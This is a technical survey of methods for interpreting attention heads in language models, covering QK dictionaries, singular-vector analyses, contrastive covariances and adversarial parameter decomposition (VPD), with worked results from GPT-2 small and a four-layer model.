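Wynroe and Sharkey let the model's behavior on real text decide which pairs matter. An ordinary autoencoder for queries and keys would waste capacity, since much of the variation in scores is among low ones that softmax turns into almost nothing. Instead, they trained two dictionaries to reproduce the attention patterns of a whole layer:

1. One dictionary reads the residual stream and produces the layer's queries, and the other produces its keys. Training compares the resulting patterns with the original ones and penalizes active features.
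2. Two further losses combine the new queries with the original keys, and the new keys with the original queries. Without these losses, the dictionaries could learn queries and keys in a different basis that gave the same scores.
3. A table lists how much each pair of query and key features adds to the score in each head. A second round of training removes as many entries as possible while keeping the patterns accurate.

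In layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at once. The table started with about 69 million entries and ended with 25,000 to 51,000. Much of this reduction was easy because 80% to 95% of the features were dead, so their entries could be removed without loss. In layer 10, only 270 query features and 466 key features were still in use. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model recovered almost all the performance it loses when the true patterns are removed. But Wynroe and Sharkey note that removing the patterns did relatively little damage, which makes this a lenient test.

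The pairs Wynroe and Sharkey found partly match what researchers knew from the indirect-object circuit. The same pair explained most of the attention to names in both L10H0, a name mover, and L10H7, the copy-suppression head. Another query feature, active on titles that precede a name, also promoted attention to names. L10H0 attended to names more strongly with some of these query features than with others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that name movers that seem redundant may specialize, each attending to names for different reasons.

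One query feature that was active on a large share of tokens made several heads attend to the marker at the start of the text. This feature may switch those heads off. If so, a head's use of an attention sink can depend on the text as well as on a fixed bias. Many other features and pairs were opaque. The method also still has to start from the full table, which could become too large in bigger models.

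Jermyn and colleagues tried QK diagonalization, which avoids the table by pairing the features from the start. Each query feature interacts only with its paired key feature. The model adds up the products, applies softmax and compares the result with the original pattern.

Jermyn and colleagues had trouble reproducing attention patterns to within a normalized error of about 0.25 while keeping far fewer pairs active than the head has dimensions. In almost every version, around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed pattern, however many features were available. The remaining features were mostly dead when they trained on a single head, and tended to cancel one another out when they trained on all the heads of a layer together. The induction features were often easy to interpret and matched more than repeated tokens. Some matched surnames, and others matched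 syllables that begin with C or K.

Jermyn and colleagues' method reproduced attention patterns too poorly to show that heads mostly perform induction. They suspect the problem is that it allows each feature only one direction on each side, and they have moved on to features with several.

### Singular vectors

An exact diagonalization of every head already exists and needs no training. The singular value decomposition writes

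$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the vectors $v_k$. A GPT-2 small head has 64 such pairs. They don't depend on the basis inside the head, because $W_{QK}$ doesn't. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used these pairs to trace communication between heads in the indirect-object circuit. But the algebra doesn't guarantee that a singular vector represents anything a person would recognize.

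Ahmad and colleagues (November 2025) claim that singular vectors separate several functions within one head. They decomposed every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small into singular directions, then trained a mask to remove as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions similar. Masking 91% of the directions lowered accuracy on the indirect-object task from 79% to 70%, and masking 97% lowered accuracy on a gendered-pronoun task from 77% to 75%. They report a minimal impact on a third task, choosing a larger number, but its exact-match score was only 33%.

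They then examined L9H6, one of the name movers. Its first direction responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token as to any other. The seventh separated names (3.52 on average) from action words such as "gave" (−4.44). The 28th responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.22 at first and 2.07 later.

This is good evidence that the head uses several directions, but weaker evidence that it has several functions. A name mover has to tell names from verbs and needs somewhere to attend when there is no name to move, so all three directions could serve the same job. The line-width head's behaviours, by contrast, occur on unrelated kinds of text. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal justification for equating singular directions with subroutines, and that they haven't established what each direction causes.

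### Why orthogonal directions might match features

Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, but a model with more features than dimensions can't keep all its features at right angles. So it is surprising that singular vectors ever match features. Franco and colleagues studied this by adding an attention head to the toy network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. The network stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another.

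After training, $W_{QK}$ had one large singular value, and the corresponding two singular vectors lined up with the two features. These features had become orthogonal to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. Only the features that a head uses need to be orthogonal for its singular vectors to match them, and training made them orthogonal because this avoided interference between stored features.

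If the features are fixed, the match is less exact. Franco and colleagues prove that for a head that should respond only to a feature $x_1$ in the query, the singular vector is proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$, where $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all query features. With only two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a head that responds to the first and ignores the second must use the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose cosine similarity with the first feature is 0.8. The singular vector therefore detects the feature but is tilted away from the features the head should ignore. It matches the feature's direction if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

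The alignment was fairly robust. It held for 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. When Franco and colleagues fixed the features and spread them as unevenly as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. The alignment could also occur with rotary position embedding. When the head had more pairs to handle than dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

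Equal strengths pose a further problem. In the simplified line-width head, $W_{QK} = 6\,p\,y^\top + 6\,n\,n^\top$, where the first term handles years and the second line breaks. Because both have strength 6, the pairs

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(p+n),\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(y+n) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(p-n),\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(y-n)$$

are an equally valid decomposition, and each of them mixes years with line breaks. In the experiment with 20 pairs, the target strengths fell in equal steps from 26 to 7, so there were no ties. A real head with two equally strong rules could have perfectly separate functions that its singular vectors fail to separate.

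Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors line up with features in real language models, without comparing them with known features. If the two line up, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's relative attention. In Pythia-160M, on the indirect-object task, one to four were usually enough for the heads in the circuit. The numbers were similarly small for most heads in GPT-2. The effect grew during training and disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random. It can't be explained just by a few large singular values, because the largest contributions often came from some of the smallest. The count somewhat understates how many singular vectors contribute, because it takes the fewest terms that add up to the total and leaves out any others that cancel.

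Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, extend the approach to ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They treat singular vectors as features that a program can label, and use these vectors to place heads in a continuous space instead of sorting heads into named types. If two singular values are nearly equal, a label could describe an arbitrary mixture of their vectors.

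### Testing for a known feature

A researcher who already has a feature in mind can avoid both dictionaries and the singular vectors of the weights. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match the query in one respect with keys that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

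If everything else is the same on average, it cancels in $\Delta C$. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give the head's query and key directions that encode the match, and the number of large singular values gives the number of these directions.

In one study, Llama-3.1-8B was given texts that place nine items in lettered boxes and then ask which box holds, say, the jam. A head can find the answer by the item's place in the list or by its identity. In the nine heads studied, place usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping one of these components between the keys of the right box and another box moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. Part of the attention scores remained unexplained.

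In a second experiment, the model had to pick out the items of one category, such as fruits, from a list. One dimension was enough for each of five categories. This may be weak evidence about the heads, because the query is for the same category every time. If the query hardly varies, $\Delta C$ is close to one average query times a difference between average keys, and such a matrix has only one large singular value whatever the head does.

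The method also depends on the researcher's idea of a feature. In toy heads with enough dimensions, Lee and colleagues recovered the size of each variable they had built into the task. However, the heads had split those variables further into independent coordinates. In heads with too few dimensions, the variables shared directions and the method no longer recovered their sizes.

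## Splitting attention weights into parts that cross heads

Singular value decomposition splits the weights of one head at a time, so a rule that several heads share is split into separate vectors for each head. Parameter decomposition instead treats the query matrices of all heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for keys, values and outputs, so a single piece can belong to several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied this idea to a complete language model, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

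### Rank-one pieces

VPD writes every weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a parameter subcomponent. It computes one number from the input, $v_c \cdot x$, and outputs $u_c$ multiplied by that number. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and unlike singular vectors, their directions don't have to be at right angles. $\Delta$ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the terms, and training keeps it small.

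Infinitely many such sums give the same matrix. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few terms on any given input. To find it, Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents together with a second network, the causal importance function:

1. The importance function reads the model's activations on a text and gives every subcomponent a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it doesn't.
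2. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$, where $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A needed subcomponent stays fully on, while an unneeded one can have any strength from 0 to 1.
3. Run the model with the masked weights and measure how far its predicted probabilities depart from the original ones (the KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical).
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce this divergence. At the same time, penalize high importance values, with a slightly heavier penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often.

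One version of step 2 uses random $r_c$. The other uses an optimizer to search for the values that do the most damage, hence the word "adversarial".

This makes "unneeded" a strict term. Suppose two subcomponents write opposite vectors, as heads A and B did to the third coordinate in the worked example at the beginning. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all unneeded subcomponents at once could count both as unneeded. But VPD has to count both as needed, because the optimizer can remove one and keep the other, which changes the output. If either of two subcomponents is enough by itself, VPD can mark just one as needed, because adding the other makes no difference.

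After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with all others reduced or turned off. When they instead set the others to damaging strengths, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six were enough to promote "her" but not to suppress competing answers. A search that included this adversarial test kept 150 subcomponents and held the probability at 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, since researchers usually check a circuit by removing everything outside it in one fixed or random way.

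### What this changes compared with a replacement layer

A Lorsa layer or a multitoken transcoder imitates an attention layer with a module of a different design, which could learn a different way to produce the same output. VPD keeps the original design, so any choice of masks gives a set of weights that can be used with the same heads, softmax and rotary embedding.

The adversarial test also discourages the splitting that gave one induction head 586 dictionary features, because a narrow extra copy of a subcomponent would distort the output whenever the optimizer switched it on in the wrong place. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens each time. In ordinary transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the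 dictionary.

VPD still depends on a large trained module. Judging by its listed dimensions, the importance function has about 540 million parameters, while the weights it helps to decompose have 28 million. It determines what counts as needed but doesn't produce the model's output. It also uses the text both before and after each token, because whether a key or value matters depends on which later tokens attend to it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) illustrates this with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the two "bank" tokens have the same activation, a function applied to one position at a time must give them the same importance, even though "manager" probably draws more on the second.

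Multitoken transcoders learn features that combine heads, although they reuse the heads' attention patterns. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* therefore goes too far when it claims that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders only on MLP layers, so it isn't known how VPD compares with Lorsa on attention.

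### The same pairs in every head

The model they decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of width 128. They trained it on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 count as in use here because their average importance is above 0.000001. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 uses a different criterion. The model needed about 205 of them at each position. In layer 1 (counting from 0), which they studied most closely, 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents were in use.

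Take a query subcomponent of this layer. Its vector $u$ has 768 numbers, 128 for each head. Write $u^h$ for the segment that belongs to head $h$. The head's query and key matrices are then

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_{Q,c}^h\, v_{Q,c}^\top, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_d u_{K,d}^h\, v_{K,d}^\top$$

apart from the small $\Delta$ terms. Putting these into the score with rotary position embedding, $s_{ij}^h = x_i^\top (W_Q^h)^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K^h\, x_j$, gives

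$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,d} \underbrace{(v_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)}_{\text{query token}} \; \underbrace{(u_{Q,c}^h)^\top R_{j-i}\, u_{K,d}^h}_{\text{head and distance}} \; \underbrace{(v_{K,d} \cdot x_j)}_{\text{key token}}$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the two subcomponents, and they are the same for all heads. Only the middle factor differs between heads, and it depends on the distance between the tokens but not on the text. In layer 1, $15 \times 48 = 720$ pairs of subcomponents describe the scores of all six heads. QK attribution has the same form, but its features come from a separately trained dictionary, and the dictionary's errors add extra terms.

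The middle factor lets one pair favour different distances in different heads. Suppose that only one plane of query and key coordinates matters, and that it rotates by 30° per token of distance. In one head, the two segments line up when the tokens are one position apart, and in another when they are four apart. If all segments have length 1, the pair's strength is:

| Distance in tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
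|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |

Real heads of this width have 64 planes that rotate at different speeds, so their profiles can be much more varied.

### Attention to recent tokens

On average, head L1H1 puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, though it looks like a previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also put substantial attention there.

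Two subcomponents stood out in the search for the cause: query subcomponent 316 (q:316) and key subcomponent 329 (k:329). They have the largest weights of their kind in the layer and are necessary at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. In L1H1 and most other heads, the pair raises the attention score most at short distances and has a weak or negative effect at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention over a set of prompts. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Second, they subtracted only the contribution of the pair q:316–k:329 from the scores on individual prompts. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in all heads that had a strong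 or moderate amount of it, which is every head in the layer except L1H4.

Subtracting the pair is a more specific test than removing q:316. That feature is active almost everywhere and takes part in many pairs, so removing it takes away much of what the layer's queries contain. Together, the two results are good evidence that this pair produces the attention to recent tokens. They don't show what the heads do with the tokens they attend to.

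### Whether the heads read different information

Six heads that attend to the same token are redundant if they copy the same information from it. If they copy different information, the layer can move more from that token than a single head could, because each head can read from only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads' OV circuits. For the directions a head reads from, they used the matrix $M = W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}$, and for the directions it writes to, $W_{OV} W_{OV}^\top$. The similarity of two heads $a$ and $b$ is

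$$\frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle}{\lVert M_a \rVert\, \lVert M_b \rVert}$$

where $\langle M_a, M_b \rangle$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Two heads that read from the same directions with the same strengths score 1, and two heads with nothing in common score 0. Random heads of this size score about $128/(768+128+1) \approx 0.14$. The comparison in the paper also gives more weight to directions along which real activations vary a lot, with a random baseline adjusted to match.

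The similarities were close to the random baseline or slightly below it for reading, and close to it or slightly above it for writing. The subspace L1H1 reads from is about as similar to those of L1H0 and L1H2 as chance would predict, and less similar to those of the other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the heads probably carry mostly different information from recent tokens, but they call the evidence weak.

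The near-baseline score is evidence against the heads being copies of each other, since copies would score close to 1. But heads that had never specialized would also score near the baseline. The comparison also covers everything each head reads, not only what it reads from recent tokens. Restricting it to positions where the model needs k:329 hardly helps, because the model needs it at almost all positions. A more direct test of redundancy would be to measure the loss after subtracting the pair from one head at a time, and then from all of them at once.

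### Attention to punctuation and line breaks

Part of L1H1's remaining attention goes to brackets, punctuation and line breaks. The key subcomponent k:119 is active on these tokens and on some common words such as "the" and "and", and the model needs it at 16% of positions. It pairs with the same query subcomponent as before, q:316, which is nearly always active, so the pair's effect depends on whether k:119 is active.

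The preferred distance differs from head to head:

| Head | Where the pair q:316–k:119 directs attention |
|---|---|
| L1H0, L1H5 | punctuation and line breaks a few tokens back |
| L1H1 | the current token, if it is one of these |
| L1H2 | very recent ones, and only mildly |
| L1H3 | fewer kinds, usually nearby (less clear) |
| L1H4 | ones many tokens back |

L1H4, which takes almost no part in attending to recent tokens, is thus the head that attends to punctuation furthest back. L1H1 takes part in both behaviours, so "previous-token head" describes only some of what it does. The evidence for this second pair is weaker because it comes from the weights and the pair's contributions on individual prompts, without an ablation like the one for q:316.

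One example suggests what the behaviour is for. After an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. In layer 1, information from the opening bracket reaches the position of "v" through both pairs, q:316–k:329 and q:316–k:119. Several of the value subcomponents that carry this information are specific to angle brackets. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the output subcomponents that the layer uses for this prediction at "v", the probability of the closing bracket fell to 0.015.

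In layer 2, a query subcomponent that is active partly because of layer 1's output again matches keys for opening brackets and similar marks. Without the layer 2 outputs, the model still predicted some kind of closing bracket but could no longer determine which. The probability of the angle bracket fell to 0.02, while that of a round one rose from 0.079 to 0.279. These removals affect everything the layer contributes to the prediction at that position, so they don't isolate the effect of k:119.

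### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour is much more localized. Query subcomponent q:308 is active on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "it is unusual" or "there remains a problem". After "he" or "they", the subcomponent is just as active but makes little difference.

This is because, in the formula for the scores, a strong query has no effect unless some earlier token activates a key subcomponent that pairs with it. Two key subcomponents pair with q:308. One, k:218, is active on "it", and the other, k:485, is active mainly on "there" but also on "here" and "it". Both pairs act mostly in L1H3 and less in L1H5, and q:308 has hardly any weight in the other four heads.

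The detector is crude. The heads sometimes attend from a verb late in a text to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two pairs overlap in that both respond to "it is", though k:218 responds more strongly. Four value subcomponents are most likely to be needed alongside either key, while another goes mainly with k:485. The two pairs may perform one function with slightly different triggers.

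### How much the spread across heads shows

No query or key subcomponent is confined to one head, but this is weak evidence by itself because VPD lets every subcomponent span all the heads, and nothing in its training rewards leaving a head out. How much weight a subcomponent has in a head also depends partly on the arbitrary choice of basis inside that head.

The middle factor in the score formula doesn't have this second problem, because a change of basis cancels out. So the evidence from pairs is better. But even a pair that acts in many heads need not be one computation. Suppose six heads have each learned separately to favour recent tokens. To do so, each needs a query and a key that stay about the same from text to text, and it can get them by reading a direction $m$ along which the residual stream barely varies. If all six heads read the same direction, their separate rules for queries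 stack into a single rank-one matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a^1 \\ \vdots \\ a^6 \end{pmatrix} m^\top$$

The same goes for the keys. VPD's penalty is then lower for one query and one key subcomponent than for six of each, and the result would look just like q:316 and k:329. A shared pair shows that the heads use the same input for this purpose, but not that they depend on one another or that a single head couldn't do the job.

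In a comment on the forum LessWrong about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the paper's authors guessed that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were active at every position. This matters most for the two subcomponents for recent tokens, because they are needed almost everywhere.

VPD put nearly all of q:308, the detector for "it is", in two heads when it could have spread it over six, so the method doesn't make every subcomponent look evenly distributed. Because q:308 is active only on certain verbs, it can't be just a by-product of a constant direction. The subcomponents that spread most widely across heads are nearly always active.

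Searching for damaging masks tests how far the individual subcomponents can be trusted. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust than it is. They don't want complete robustness, though, because inactive parts of a model always add a little noise, and an optimizer could select the noise that points in one direction.

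The result also changes with the random starting point. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions read, 0.48 for those written and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrices. For the whole matrices, it was 0.01 before training. Transcoders with their usual training objective reached 0.81, but transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored slightly lower than VPD's read and write directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally good decompositions may exist. Since they report only averages, it is unknown whether a second run would also find a single pair behind the attention to recent tokens.

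These results all come from a small model, and mostly from one of its four attention layers. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't examined in general how attention subcomponents in different layers work together, though the bracket example shows one case.

### Sparse factors instead of learned importance

A second way of splitting weights could in principle check these findings. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$, multiplied by the matching row of $B$, is again a rank-one piece, but it reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. The method needs no importance function and little or no text.

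Yan and colleagues applied their method to attention as well as MLPs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once and, after further training of the nonzero entries, could still extract circuits from the result. But their direct comparisons with VPD use single MLP matrices. In these, the standard form of VPD didn't reproduce the model accurately enough for a fair test of circuits, so they used a variant trained to match the matrix's own output. Their method usually needed fewer connections for the same performance. However, they measured performance by setting the units outside a circuit to their average values, which is a milder test than searching for the most damaging combination.

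They report these results for tasks and whole circuits rather than for heads, so the results neither support nor contradict the claim that subcomponents cross heads. Counting the heads that each unit writes to would be simple, but the count would be harder to interpret in GPT-2 than in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues used. GPT-2 has no rotary embedding to restrict the basis of its queries and keys, so a different set of sparse units could fit best under another choice of basis.
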